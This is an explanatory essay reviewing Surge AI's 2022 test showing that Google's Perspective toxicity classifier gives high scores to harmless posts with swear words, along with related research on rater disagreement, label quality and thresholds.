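# Surge AI's test of whether toxicity classifiers only detect swear words

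## Toxicity scoring and swear words before Surge AI's test, 2017 to 2021

A toxicity classifier is a program that estimates how likely people are to find a comment abusive. The best known is Perspective, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit. In a blog post titled "Holy $#!t: Are popular toxicity models simply profanity detectors?", the data-labeling company Surge AI reported that Perspective scored 61% of a set of harmless posts containing swear words above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Websites use these scores to decide which comments to hold back, and AI developers have used them to choose training text for language models. A classifier that reacts to the word "fuck" regardless of context will therefore filter out many harmless comments along with the abusive ones.

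Researchers had been running into the same problem since 2017, the year Perspective came out.

### How Perspective works

Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, trace the project to a meeting between its developers and women who had been targets of Gamergate, a campaign of online harassment. The developers concluded that abuse makes people stop talking, and their definition of toxicity reflects this. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and will probably make someone leave the discussion. By this definition, "You are an idiot" is toxic, but "I think you're wrong about the budget" isn't, even if it annoys somebody. Jigsaw (2021) reported that the service was handling 500 million requests a day by February 2021. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives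 December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.

To build the classifier, Jigsaw took comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and other sites and had crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, label them. At least ten workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the conversation it came from. They also marked whether the comment was profane, insulting, threatening and so on. Jigsaw then merged the ratings into a single label. According to its documentation, as reproduced by ModsysML, this label is the share of raters who called the comment toxic, so six out of ten gives 0.6. Some of this material is public, including *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, which contains over 100,000 comments from English Wikipedia, each labeled by several crowd workers.

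The raters' instructions were looser than the public definition. Raters were to label a comment toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise" likely to make someone leave. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that this wording made rudeness alone enough for the label. That left some room for raters who found all swearing rude to label it all toxic, although Surge AI notes that Jigsaw also told raters not to mark swearing in a positive spirit as toxic.

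Software then turned every word in the comments into a word embedding, a long list of numbers that places words with similar uses close together. A neural network took these numbers as input, and training adjusted the network until its outputs came close to the raters' labels. Rieder and Skop describe the result as a kind of statistical "if-then" in which certain words and combinations of words raise the score.

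The same process gives a new comment a toxicity score between 0 and 1. The score is meant to estimate the share of people who would perceive the comment as toxic, not how severe it is. Perspective's documentation on GitHub gives the example of "You are an idiot", which might score 0.8 because 8 out of 10 people would perceive it as toxic. A much nastier comment could get the same score. Hartmann and colleagues doubt even the 8-out-of-10 interpretation, because Jigsaw scaled the scores against a dataset that was half toxic, unlike any real comment section.

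Each website picks a score threshold and treats every comment above it as toxic. Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments*, an add-on for comment sections, by default warns the writer and rejects the comment if it scores above 0.8. A more careful site could publish everything below 0.9 and send the rest to a human moderator.

The site will make two kinds of mistake wherever it sets the threshold. A false positive is a harmless comment that the classifier marks as toxic, such as "this song is fucking brilliant", and a false negative is a toxic comment that it misses, such as "people like you should go back where you came from". Lowering the threshold catches more abuse but also stops more harmless comments. Conversation AI, the research project behind Perspective, advised against automated moderation early on because "the models make too many errors", which makes automatic rejection at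 0.8 a risky default.

### How one word comes to decide the score

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the training data contain 1,000 comments with the word "fuck", and raters called 900 of them toxic. A model that has learned only to treat the word as toxic is already right about those 900. To get the other 100 right, it would have to learn how people swear when they're delighted, which is much harder, and it has only 100 examples to learn from. So the model learns to rely on the word itself. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, calls this "lexical bias", meaning that some words appear so often in toxic training comments that they raise the score of harmless text too.

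A toxicity classifier can learn to treat neutral words as toxic even when its training comments are labeled correctly. In 2017, users noticed that Jigsaw's model gave "I am a gay black woman" a high toxicity score and "I am a man" a low one. The developers had already checked the raters' labels for accuracy. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a second audit showed that most training comments with words for race, religion or gender really were toxic, and that there were too few friendly or neutral ones for the model to learn that the words themselves were neutral.

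Swear words may also have contributed. A person familiar with Jigsaw told Fortune (2017) that the comments with such identity phrases often contained swear words or other offensive language. If that's right, "gay" got its toxicity score partly because it often appeared alongside such language.

As a remedy, Jigsaw's researchers listed 51 common identity terms and, according to Rieder and Skop, added harmless Wikipedia articles containing those terms to the training data until the balance between toxic and non-toxic examples looked normal. This worked well for the words on the list. The same method probably wouldn't work for "fuck", since encyclopedia articles rarely contain swearing. The developers would need examples of friendly swearing from real conversations, labeled by people who recognize it as friendly.

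### Small tests by outsiders

The first outside test of Perspective came in February 2017, within days of its demonstration page opening to the public. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) negated nine rude sample sentences from the site. "If they voted for Hilary they are idiots" scored 90%, and the version with "not idiots" still scored 81%. Negation lowered the nine scores by 6 to 15 points, and none fell below 65%. The sentences contain insults rather than swear words, but the pattern is what one would expect from a model that gives "idiot" a lot of weight and "not" almost none.

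In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) mostly studied seven academic hate speech classifiers, but they also tested Perspective with actual swearing. They typed in five sentences by hand, with and without a common English curse word that they print as "F".

| Sentence | Score without the curse word | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| You are (F) great | 0.03 | 0.82 |
| I (F) love you | 0.02 | 0.77 |
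| I am (F) tired ("so tired" in the original) | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| Food is (F) amazing | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| Oh F! ("Oh damn!" in the original) | 0.64 | 0.96 |

Five sentences that the researchers made up can't show how often this happens on a real site. The outcome also depends on the site's threshold. At 0.8 a site would reject "You are F great", while at 0.9 it would reject only "Oh F!". Still, a compliment's jump from 0.03 to 0.82 is hard to explain by anything other than the one word that changed. The scores come from the 2018 version of Perspective. Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time, sometimes without announcing it, so later versions may give different scores.

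The academic classifiers had a similar weakness. Gröndahl and colleagues ran five of them on tweets that raters had called offensive but not hateful, and four classified most of them as hateful. The fifth was 89% correct, but the researchers found that this was because it had learned to treat unknown words as harmless, and over 40% of the words in a typical tweet were missing from its vocabulary.

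Arguably, none of this is an error. Toxicity isn't the same as hate speech, and Jigsaw's definition includes rudeness, so a sentence with a curse word in it may be toxic. Gröndahl and colleagues accept that the boundary is a matter of judgment, but they argue that a comment is clearly a false positive if it is classed as bad only because of curse words that aren't aimed at any person or group. They suggest that future classifiers try ignoring single curse words.

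The problem persisted in classifiers built on better language models. Laura Hanu, James Thewlis and Sasha Haco of Unitary, a content-moderation company, built Detoxify, a set of three free toxicity classifiers. They started from transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and trained them on the comments Jigsaw had released for three public competitions. Transformers take the whole sentence into account, but in early 2021 Hanu, Thewlis and Haco warned in Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content* that an insult or a swear word almost always led to a high score, whatever the writer's intent or tone. "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" scored 99.7%, compared with 0.05% when "stupid" was removed.

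That jump is bigger than any in the Perspective table, even though the model is of a more modern kind and the word insults only an essay. This is only one example, but it suggests the problem lay more in the training data than in the type of network. Gröndahl and colleagues had reached a similar view in 2018, after they trained different architectures on the same dataset and got nearly the same results.

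### The 2021 survey of 17,280 people

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) reported the first large comparison in this group. The researchers, from Stanford, Google and the University of Illinois, collected 549,058 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan between December 2019 and August 2020. Most online comments are harmless, so a random sample would have wasted most of the raters' time. Instead, the researchers used Perspective's scores to choose 107,620 comments, taking extra from the ranges where people had disagreed most in a pilot study. Half of the final set scored between 0.5 and 0.8, and only 5% scored above 0.9.

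They then recruited 17,280 adults in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each task had 20 comments, shown without context, and five people rated each comment on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic".

All five raters gave the same rating to only 15% of the comments. Even among comments with a median rating of "not at all toxic", they were unanimous on only 28%. When all five agreed that a comment was toxic, they ticked the same categories, such as insult, threat or profanity, in only 0.4% of cases.

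Some of this disagreement was about swearing. In a pilot, the researchers asked people what they look for when judging whether a comment is toxic. About a fifth of the answers mentioned profanity, and roughly 60% mentioned insults. People who called religion very important had 1.84 times the odds of rating a comment as toxic, compared with people who called it unimportant, and religious participants stood out most in how often they ticked profanity and threats. A classifier that reacts to swear words therefore matches some readers' taste but can't match everyone's. Kumar and colleagues found that choosing a separate threshold for each person raised average accuracy from 0.37 to 0.68.

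Perspective's highest scores often didn't match the majority view. The researchers counted a comment as toxic if its median rating was at least "moderately toxic". By that standard, 51% of the comments with scores of 0.9 or more were toxic, and 37% of those between 0.8 and 0.9. Both figures are far below 90%, though they would be higher if "slightly toxic" counted too.

Kumar and colleagues picked the 200 comments where Perspective's scores differed most from the raters', 100 scored too high and 100 too low, and two people sorted them by theme. Of those scored too high, 82% contained profanity that the raters didn't find toxic. Perspective gave "Holy shit, you are perfect!" a score of 0.83, but every rater had called it not at all toxic, so differences in taste can't explain that gap. Another 4% used a negative word for emphasis, as in "The stupid tongue! :D Cutest thing".

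The 82% describes only the 100 worst overestimates, so it doesn't mean that Perspective gets 82% of harmless swearing wrong. To estimate that rate, one would have to collect harmless posts with swear words and count how many get a high score. None of these studies had done that with Perspective.

Of the 100 comments that Perspective had scored too low, 39% were identity attacks against minorities, women or LGBTQ+ people, 17% were political messages, 11% were adult content and 9% were threats of violence or rape. A classifier that relies on rude words will tend to miss abuse in polite words, and other models of the time had the same problem. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) tested several methods for reducing classifiers' reliance on such words, and every resulting model did poorly on toxic text without an obviously toxic word in it. Changes to the training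 method helped somewhat, and filtering the training data helped less. Participants in the survey found the Reddit comment "Kids with hoodies are going to be our future criminals" toxic, though it contains no swear words.

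## Surge AI's test of Perspective on 1,000 posts with swear words

Surge AI published its test in January 2022 without a byline. Plushcap, a website that catalogs company blogs, dates the post to January 22 and lists no author, though it credits several other Surge AI posts to Edwin Chen, who leads the company. The test is therefore best attributed to Surge AI rather than to Chen. According to Plushcap's *Surge AI on HN*, the post reached the programmers' forum Hacker News on January 25 and drew 211 comments. Surge AI's *2022 Blog Recap* (2022) lists it as the company's third most popular post of the year.

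### The Britney Spears fan

Surge AI starts with an imaginary fan who posts "Holy shit. This album is fucking amazing!" about a new Britney Spears album. The site holds the post for review. The fan takes out "fucking" and tries "Holy shit! This album is amaaazing", but that doesn't get through either. The fan then tries "fuck yes. the OG bad bitch is BACK", and the site threatens to suspend the account.

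The site is invented, but Surge AI did run the three posts through Perspective, which scored them 0.9323, 0.9289 and 0.9813. Taking out "fucking" lowered the score by less than 0.004, so a single "shit" was apparently enough to put a rave review above 0.9. The post with "bad bitch" scored highest. "Bitch" is usually an insult, but here the phrase is a compliment to a confident woman.

Surge AI then rewrote the posts without the swearing. "Holy cow. This album is amazing" scored 0.25, and "yes. the OG britney is BACK" scored 0.08. Surge AI concluded that the profanity had caused the high scores.

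That's probably right, but there are only two rewrites for three posts, and both change more than one thing. The "Holy cow" version also loses its exclamation mark. In the other, "britney" replaces "bad bitch", so we can't tell how much of the 0.90 drop came from "fuck" and how much from "bitch". Changing only "shit" to "cow" would have been a better test. Gröndahl and colleagues had done this with their compliments in 2018, and given the jumps they saw, punctuation probably doesn't explain much of Surge AI's drop.

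### What the 61% and 87% mean

Surge AI acknowledged that its three examples were anecdotal, so its team of native English speakers gathered 1,000 real social media posts, 500 with non-toxic profanity and 500 with toxic profanity. Among the non-toxic posts, Perspective gave "Fuck yeah!!!!!" a toxicity score of 0.93, a post calling Ricky Gervais's series *After Life* "a fucking rollercoaster" 0.94, and "Fuck dude, nurses are the shit" 0.99. The last is hard for a classifier because "the shit" means "excellent", and removing "the" would turn the sentence into an insult to nurses.

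Perspective gave scores above 0.9 to 61% of the harmless posts and 87% of the toxic ones. Surge AI reported only these percentages, but the counts can be calculated from them.

| | Harmless posts | Toxic posts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.9 | 305 | 435 | 740 |
| Score of 0.9 or less | 195 | 65 | 260 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

With a threshold of 0.9, Perspective made 305 false positives and 65 false negatives. It classified 63% of the 1,000 posts correctly, compared with the 50% that a coin toss would get. Of the 740 posts it flagged, 59% were toxic.

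The 59% depends on Surge AI's choice of an even split between harmless and toxic posts, which real sites are unlikely to match. If nine in ten posts with swear words were harmless, then out of 1,000 such posts, Perspective would flag 549 of the 900 harmless ones and 87 of the 100 toxic ones. Only 87 of the 636 flagged posts, about 14%, would be toxic. Nine in ten is an assumption, since Surge AI didn't measure how common friendly swearing is, but the more of it a community has, the smaller the share of flagged posts that are toxic.

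A moderator who knows that a post contains swearing, and starts from a 10% chance that it's toxic, would learn little from a score above 0.9 but rather more from a lower one. In the same example, 364 posts score 0.9 or less, and only 13 of them (under 4%) are toxic.

### Is Perspective "simply" a profanity detector?

The post's title is a question about whether toxicity classifiers only detect swear words. By the end of the year, Surge AI was answering yes, writing that popular toxicity models "are merely profanity detectors".

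Surge AI's numbers don't support the claim that Perspective only detects swear words. A program that flagged every post with a swear word would flag all 1,000, the same rate in both groups. Perspective's rates differed by 26 percentage points, so something besides the presence of a swear word affects its score. Chance can't explain the difference, because with 500 posts in each group, its 95% margin of error is about 5 points either way.

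The 26-point gap doesn't show that Perspective used context. If the toxic posts contained more swear words, or nastier ones, a program that simply added up a fixed weight for each word would also produce a gap. The separation is also weak for practical purposes, because a threshold that catches 87% of the abuse also catches most of the friendly swearing.

Perspective also gives high scores to insults without swear words, which a pure profanity detector would miss. *peRspective* (Votta, 2019), the guide to a software package for running the classifier, shows the results for a few sample comments in July 2021. One comment that ends with "The commenter is just an idiot" scored 0.93, about the same as the Britney Spears album posts.

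By Surge AI's description, every post in its benchmark contains profanity, so the benchmark can't show how much politely worded hatred Perspective misses. A full test would also need harmless and toxic posts without swearing. Kumar and colleagues had already found examples of Perspective missing politely worded hatred, which may be worse for the people targeted than flagging harmless swearing.

The title also refers to "models", but Surge AI tested only one. Other models probably have the same problem, since Detoxify's makers had already admitted to it in Scientific American. The 61% figure applies only to Perspective's toxicity score at a threshold of 0.9.

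The threshold could matter a lot. Surge AI printed the scores of six harmless posts, including the three about Britney Spears, and four of the six lie between 0.92 and 0.94. A threshold of 0.95 would let those four through. If the other harmless posts are similar, a small increase would remove many of the false positives. It would also let more abuse through, but it's impossible to tell how much without the full list of scores. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 could only raise the 61%.

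### Who decided which posts were toxic?

Surge AI didn't report how many people judged each post or how often they agreed. This matters because raters in the survey by Kumar and colleagues often disagreed. Surge AI's team looked for examples of each kind, though, and people who do that tend to pick clear cases. It's hard to imagine a rater finding "Fuck yeah!!!!!" abusive. But examples picked this way may not be typical of how people swear online. Loud, enthusiastic posts are easy to find, and they may get higher scores than a "damn" in the middle of a long comment.

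Moderate labeling errors wouldn't change the result much. If one in ten of the posts labeled harmless were really toxic, and Perspective flagged 87% of those, as it did with the other toxic posts, they would account for about 44 of the 305 false positives. The other 261 or so would come from 450 harmless posts, a false positive rate of 58%.

It is unclear which posts Surge AI tested. The company told readers they could download the benchmark from its GitHub page. Webb (2022), in *Surge AI's Free Toxicity Dataset*, presented a set of 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic comments on January 21, the day before the date of the blog post. The size and timing match, but Webb, who ran the company's product team, doesn't say that every comment contains a swear word. Surge AI also asked team members to pick comments they "personally found toxic" rather than apply a strict definition of toxicity. According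 to Surge AI's description, the file has one column for the text and one for the verdict, so it doesn't include Perspective's scores.

Some of the toxic comments in the file contain no swearing. Mathew's (2022) tutorial for the software company Nyckel, *Content Moderation using SurgeAI's Toxicity Dataset*, quotes four comments from the file. The two labeled "toxic" are "Democrats are terrorists" and a comment comparing the Democratic Party to "a bunch of thugs".

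So either Surge AI released a different set from the one it tested, or some posts in the benchmark had no swear words. If 87% of the toxic posts and 61% of the harmless ones contained a swear word, a plain word list would reproduce Surge AI's result, and the 26-point gap would not be evidence that Perspective does more than detect swear words. If some of the harmless posts had no swear words, Perspective probably let most of those through, so its error rate on the harmless posts that did contain them would be higher than 61%.

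Counting the swear words in each half of the file would show how far it departs from Surge AI's description. Until someone does that, the 61% and 87% are best read as results for the benchmark Surge AI described, not necessarily for the one it released.

### The default threshold and the "open source" model

Surge AI called 0.9 "the default threshold suggestion", but Jigsaw's documentation, in the copy on ModsysML, doesn't name a single default. It gives 0.9 only as an example, for a platform with few moderators. For researchers, it suggests 0.7 or 0.9 for studying harassment, and 0.9 or 0.95 for filtering toxic text out of a dataset.

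The companies that built Perspective into their software chose their own thresholds. Coral Project chose 0.8, while Discourse, which makes forum software, suggests 0.85 for warning people before they post and 0.9 for alerting moderators. Surge AI's threshold wasn't the default, but it was reasonable, and fairly lenient by these standards.

Surge AI also described Perspective as "open source", which is only partly true. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) describes much of the code and many of the experiments, research data and models as open source. Conversation AI's public repositories include a toolkit for moderators and a collection of model-building experiments. But the model that answered requests ran on Google's servers, and outsiders could only send it text and get scores back. Hartmann and colleagues call it proprietary, and in 2026 they were still asking Jigsaw to release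 the model versions.

The model was not open, so outside researchers could not save the January 2022 version and repeat the test on it. They had to use whichever version Jigsaw was running at the time, and scores could differ greatly between versions. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), researchers rescored a public collection of text snippets with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 snippets changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only around 200 changed from non-toxic to toxic. A later test of Surge AI's posts could therefore produce a figure quite different from 61% without either result being wrong.

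### Severe toxicity and human review

Jigsaw knew about the problem with friendly swearing and offered a partial remedy. Perspective could also return a "severe toxicity" score, meant for very hateful or aggressive comments. Jigsaw described this score, in a passage Votta reproduces, as "much less sensitive" to milder toxicity, including comments with "positive uses of curse words". This description treats positive swearing as mild toxicity, which is odd because Jigsaw's instructions told raters not to mark it as toxic.

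The two scores came from the same kind of neural network, but the training examples differed. According to an older description in *perspective package*, the severe model learned to recognize comments that crowd workers had rated "very toxic". This should make it less sensitive to harmless swearing, because a rater who dislikes swearing might mark "this song is fucking brilliant" as toxic but is unlikely to mark it as very toxic. The word "fuck" would still be common in the worst comments, so it would probably keep some of its effect on the score.

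Discourse tells forum owners that, at the default settings, the standard model flags "I fucking love you man", with the swear word partly censored, but the severe model doesn't. The paper *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (2020) scored several years of posts from 4chan's politics board with both models and noted that the severe one reacts less to friendly swearing.

Surge AI didn't report severe toxicity scores for its 1,000 posts, so its test doesn't show how well the remedy works. This is probably the test's most important omission, because a site owner unhappy with the 61% could have switched scores by changing one setting.

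The switch would have had a price. Votta's sample comments show how much lower the severe scores can be:

| Comment | Toxicity | Severe toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| "This is dumb and childish, please go f… yourself" (end of the comment) | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| "The commenter is just an idiot" (end of the comment) | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| "What the hell is going on?" | 0.61 | 0.32 |

Discourse suggests lowering the threshold to 0.7 for the severe score. At that level the "idiot" comment still gets through, even though it's a plain insult that fits Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, so a site that wants to stop ordinary rudeness can't rely on the severe score alone.

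Surge AI itself gave the other reply to its criticism when it wrote that marking all profanity as toxic "can make perfect sense" if the classifier is only a first pass and people make the final decision. Jigsaw also recommended this kind of use.

How well this works depends on the workload. The gain is modest in the earlier example of 1,000 posts with swear words, of which 100 are toxic. Without the classifier, moderators would have to read all 1,000. With it, they read 636, about a third fewer, but miss 13 of the toxic posts.

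How a false positive affects the writer of a harmless post depends on what the site does with flagged posts. Discourse's plugin can alert moderators to posts that are already up, so a false positive may take a few seconds of a moderator's time and not affect the writer at all. On a site that holds posts back until someone has read them, 549 harmless posts would appear late, and a fan's reaction to a new album matters less the next day. Coral's plugin rejects the comment, which is closest to what happens to the Britney Spears fan.

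Surge AI also defended blanket flagging by saying that some people don't want their children to see curse words, whatever the sentiment behind them. That is fair, but it doesn't require a toxicity score. Jigsaw lists a separate profanity score among Perspective's features, so a site for children could have used that score to block swearing and kept the toxicity score for abuse.

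## Edwin Chen's explanation: the people who label the data

Chen blames poor human labels. He made this argument in a September 2022 interview with the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Gillian Diebold published the interview as *5 Q's for Edwin Chen, CEO of Surge AI*. Chen said Surge AI had investigated many hate speech and toxicity models, and that many were "merely profanity detectors". He added that a lot of hateful speech contains no profanity and that many communities swear in positive ways.

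The first claim is much broader than the published test, which covered only Perspective. Chen didn't name the other models or give figures for them. His two additions are better supported, since Kumar and colleagues had already found that Perspective missed politely worded hatred and flagged friendly swearing.

In its post about Perspective, Surge AI blamed much of the problem on datasets made by "non-fluent labelers who pattern match on profanity". Its evidence comes from a different Google dataset, GoEmotions.

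### The GoEmotions review

*GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) describes about 58,000 Reddit comments tagged with 27 emotions or "neutral". Three of the 82 raters read each comment, and two more read it if none of the three agreed on an emotion.

Chen told Diebold that his team trained a model on the dataset and it did "shockingly poorly". The team then took 1,000 random comments and asked Surge AI's own raters whether the original emotion label was reasonably accurate. According to Surge AI, they found strong errors in 308, or 30.8%, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points for a sample of that size.

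Two of the errors involve swearing. Raters labeled "LETS FUCKING GOOOOO" as "anger" and "hell yeah my brother" as "annoyance", although both writers are plainly excited. They labeled a third comment, "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite.", as "love", so they must have missed the sarcasm.

Most of the errors that Surge AI prints are unrelated to swearing. They involve sarcasm, American politics, Reddit jokes or, in the case of "These 2 are repulsive little kids" (labeled "approval"), no obvious difficulty. Surge AI didn't report how many of the 308 errors contained swear words, which is the number most relevant to Chen's explanation.

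Surge AI blames two features of Google's method. The first is that raters saw each comment alone, without the author's name or the Reddit forum where it appeared. "His traps hide the fucking sun" makes little sense until you know it comes from a bodybuilding forum and "traps" are shoulder muscles. The second is that all the raters were from India, while Reddit is full of American slang and memes.

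These faults are hard to separate. The "traps" comment might also baffle an American who doesn't lift weights. Surge AI could have shown the same comments, still without context, to Indian and American raters and compared their answers, but it didn't report doing so.

The complaint about context has some independent support. *Emo Pillars* (2025), a paper on emotion classifiers, notes the rather low agreement among GoEmotions raters and cites research showing that more labels fit a comment when its context is missing. But if several labels fit, a second team will reject some of the first team's choices even if nobody was careless. Still, Surge AI asked a lenient question, since a reviewer who would have chosen "joy" could accept "excitement" as reasonable. So I would not dismiss the 30%, though another team might get a different number.

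Surge AI's description of Google's raters as "non-fluent" is harder to defend, because the same post quotes the researchers' statement that all of them were "native English speakers from India". A native speaker may still not know what "bae" means. The fair criticism is that the raters didn't know American internet slang, and Demszky and colleagues list the all-Indian rater pool as a possible source of bias. They also cite research in which Indian and American English speakers judged emotions in similar ways, but that research was about tone of voice, so it is weak evidence about slang.

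Like the raters, Demszky and colleagues may have linked swearing with anger. They removed the most offensive comments but kept milder vulgar ones because they considered them "central to learning about negative emotions". In the finished dataset, "fuck" is the word most strongly associated with anger. Some of that association must be real, since angry people swear.

### How Surge AI would label the data

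For its own relabeling, Surge AI chose native speakers of American English who were heavy users of Reddit and other social media. It tested them on sarcasm, idioms, profanity and memes. Only people who understood "But muh narrative! Orange man caused this!!!!!" as mockery of Donald Trump's critics could work on the project. Surge AI also had people recheck human labels that differed from a model's prediction.

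The second check has a weakness when it comes to swearing, because it works best on mistakes that the checking model doesn't also make. If the model has learned that "fuck" means anger, its prediction will match the label of a rater who mislabels "LETS FUCKING GOOOOO" as anger, so nobody will look at that label again. The check will also send a correct label of "excitement" back for review.

For toxicity, Chen also wants raters with a range of political views. He told Diebold that people differ about what is toxic, and that a dataset shouldn't be biased toward one political or demographic group. This is hard to reconcile with using exams to select raters. Exams suit questions with right answers, such as what "bae" means, but an exam on whether a harsh joke about a politician is toxic would select people who agree with whoever wrote the exam.

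Even good labels go out of date. In *Free Toxicity Dataset (September 2022)*, Scott Heiner (2022), who ran business development and operations at Surge AI, gave the example of "Let's go Brandon", a slogan that means "fuck Joe Biden". Biden's supporters then took over the joke with their own meme, "Dark Brandon". A model trained only on older posts might treat every mention of "Brandon" as hostile. To address this, Surge AI released a fresh sample of 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic comments that September.

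Even perfect raters would not solve this problem. A rater who labeled "Let's go Brandon" harmless before it became a slogan was right at the time, and the only remedy is to keep collecting and labeling new posts.

### Insults that Twitter missed

Surge AI also looked for false negatives. For *Real-World ML Failures* (2022), Heiner had the company's raters collect hateful or toxic tweets in November 2022, and checked that people on both sides of American politics agreed about them. Twitter hid replies it considered toxic behind "Show More" buttons, so outsiders could see which ones its system had let through. The misses included replies containing "GYF", short for "go fuck yourself", and "L O S E R" with spaces between the letters.

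Heiner took these as a sign that Twitter didn't process variant spellings properly. That's plausible, but it isn't obviously a labeling problem. A rater could label "L O S E R" correctly and the software could still miss it because it treats the word as five separate letters. Twitter's system was also not Perspective.

The examples can't give an error rate either. Heiner reported that such tweets were easy to find within minutes, but on a site as large as Twitter, that could be true whether the system misses 1% of toxic replies or 50%. To estimate the rate, Surge AI would have had to have people label a random sample of replies, then count how many of the toxic ones Twitter had left visible.

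### Do bad labels explain Perspective's scores?

After listing the GoEmotions errors, Surge AI asks whether it is any surprise that Google's toxicity classifier only detects profanity. This is the weakest step in the argument. GoEmotions is an emotion dataset, its paper came out three years after Perspective, and Surge AI offers no evidence that Jigsaw trained Perspective on it.

Jigsaw's labels came from a separate and much larger effort. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reports that one of Jigsaw's public datasets includes the individual judgments of almost 9,000 raters. GoEmotions had 82. Having more raters doesn't necessarily make the labels better, but the GoEmotions raters' errors are little evidence of how well Jigsaw's raters did.

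Jigsaw had also told its raters not to mark friendly swearing as toxic because, as Surge AI reports, it is unlikely to drive people out of a discussion. Raters could still record the swear word under a separate question about profanity.

Chen could reply that crowd workers skim instructions, and he may be right. But to support his explanation, he would then need to count how many friendly comments with swear words Jigsaw's raters marked as toxic. Surge AI didn't publish such a count.

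The closest thing to an audit came later, in *A Disaggregated Dataset on English Offensiveness Containing Spans* (Pachinger, Goldzycher and colleagues, 2025). Data science students relabeled 1,983 Wikipedia comments from one of Jigsaw's public datasets, and their labels broadly agreed with Jigsaw's. The researchers also examined 60 comments that the students had labeled "toxic" by three votes to two. They found that 46 were judgment calls, usually borderline insults, while only 7 were clearly toxic and 4 clearly not.

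That doesn't look like a dataset in which 30% of the labels are wrong. But the audit covers few of the comments at issue here, because Pachinger and colleagues left out toxic comments that Jigsaw's raters had also marked as obscene. Most of the students came from Eastern Europe, so they might have missed some of the same American slang.

*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) offers a little more evidence on whether crowd workers react to single words. It uses Civil Comments, a public collection of news comments with crowd labels. A single rater called 6% of harmless comments toxic if they didn't contain "you", and 10% if they contained it four or more times. For the language model Claude Haiku, the figures were 12% and 51%. So a labeler can be swayed by a single word, but these human raters were swayed only slightly. Since "you" isn't a swear word, somebody would have to repeat the comparison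 with a word like "fuck" to find out whether the same holds for swearing.

A model can also learn to rely too heavily on a word from accurate labels, as Jigsaw's did with identity terms. In the earlier invented example, raters labeled 900 of 1,000 comments containing the word "fuck" as toxic. If better raters changed 50 of those labels to harmless, 850 would still be toxic, and a model that looked only at the word would be right 85% of the time. If they changed 400, that model would be right only half the time, and it would have to learn something else to do better. Chen's explanation works only if the error rate is closer to the second case.

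### Disagreement that isn't error

Chen's word "mislabeled" implies that each comment has a correct label, which is often doubtful for toxicity. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues at Google and Jigsaw tested how much toxicity labels depend on who assigns them. They gave the same 25,500 news comments to three groups of American raters: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and people who belonged to neither group. Five raters from each group judged each comment.

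The annotators all had to score at least 75% on an entrance test, much as Surge AI recommends. The researchers left ambiguous comments about the two identity groups out of the test to avoid dictating the right answers.

On average the groups differed only slightly. LGBTQ raters had about 4% higher odds of giving a more toxic rating than the comparison group, and African American raters showed no statistically significant difference. But on about 12% of comments, an identity group's average differed from the comparison group's by at least one point on the four-point scale. Some of these gaps must be due to chance, since any two sets of five people will sometimes disagree. The groups disagreed far less about whether a comment contained profanity, with gaps that large on under 1% of comments.

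One commenter wrote, "he's not brown enough for ya to be labeled a terrorist". All the comparison raters called this toxic, and none of the African American raters did, presumably because they read it as sarcasm about racism. This is among the most extreme disagreements in the study, but it seems unlikely that either group simply failed to understand the English.

The study comes closer to testing whether labels change a classifier than anything from Surge AI does. Goyal and colleagues trained three models of the same type on the same comments, each with one group's labels. They measured how often each model scored a toxic text above a harmless one. A rate of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. HateCheck is a set of test sentences for hate speech detectors.

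| Labels from | HateCheck | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 0.746 | 0.903 |
| LGBTQ raters | 0.792 | 0.869 |
| African American raters | 0.709 | 0.914 |
| Perspective, for comparison | 0.664 | 0.974 |

So the raters do matter, as Chen says. But the model trained on LGBTQ raters' labels did best on HateCheck and worst on Civil Comments, so it's hard to call either set of labels the best. Perspective had far more training data than the other three and still came last on HateCheck. The study didn't test friendly swearing separately, so we can't draw conclusions about it from these results.

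Showing raters more context would not necessarily reduce false positives either. *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* reports experiments in which people judged a higher proportion of comments toxic when they could see the context. Context should help with "his traps hide the fucking sun", but it can also reveal that a mild-looking reply is a jab at somebody.

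### The experiment that would decide it

Surge AI sells data labeling, so it profits if AI developers believe that their labels are bad and that better raters would fix them. When Chen (2020) introduced the company in *Surge*, he invited readers to get in touch if they needed "a high-quality labeling workforce". The company has since passed $1 billion in revenue, according to Lenny's Newsletter's *The 100-person AI lab that became Anthropic and Google's secret weapon*. This financial interest doesn't make Chen wrong, but it is a reason to test his explanation directly.

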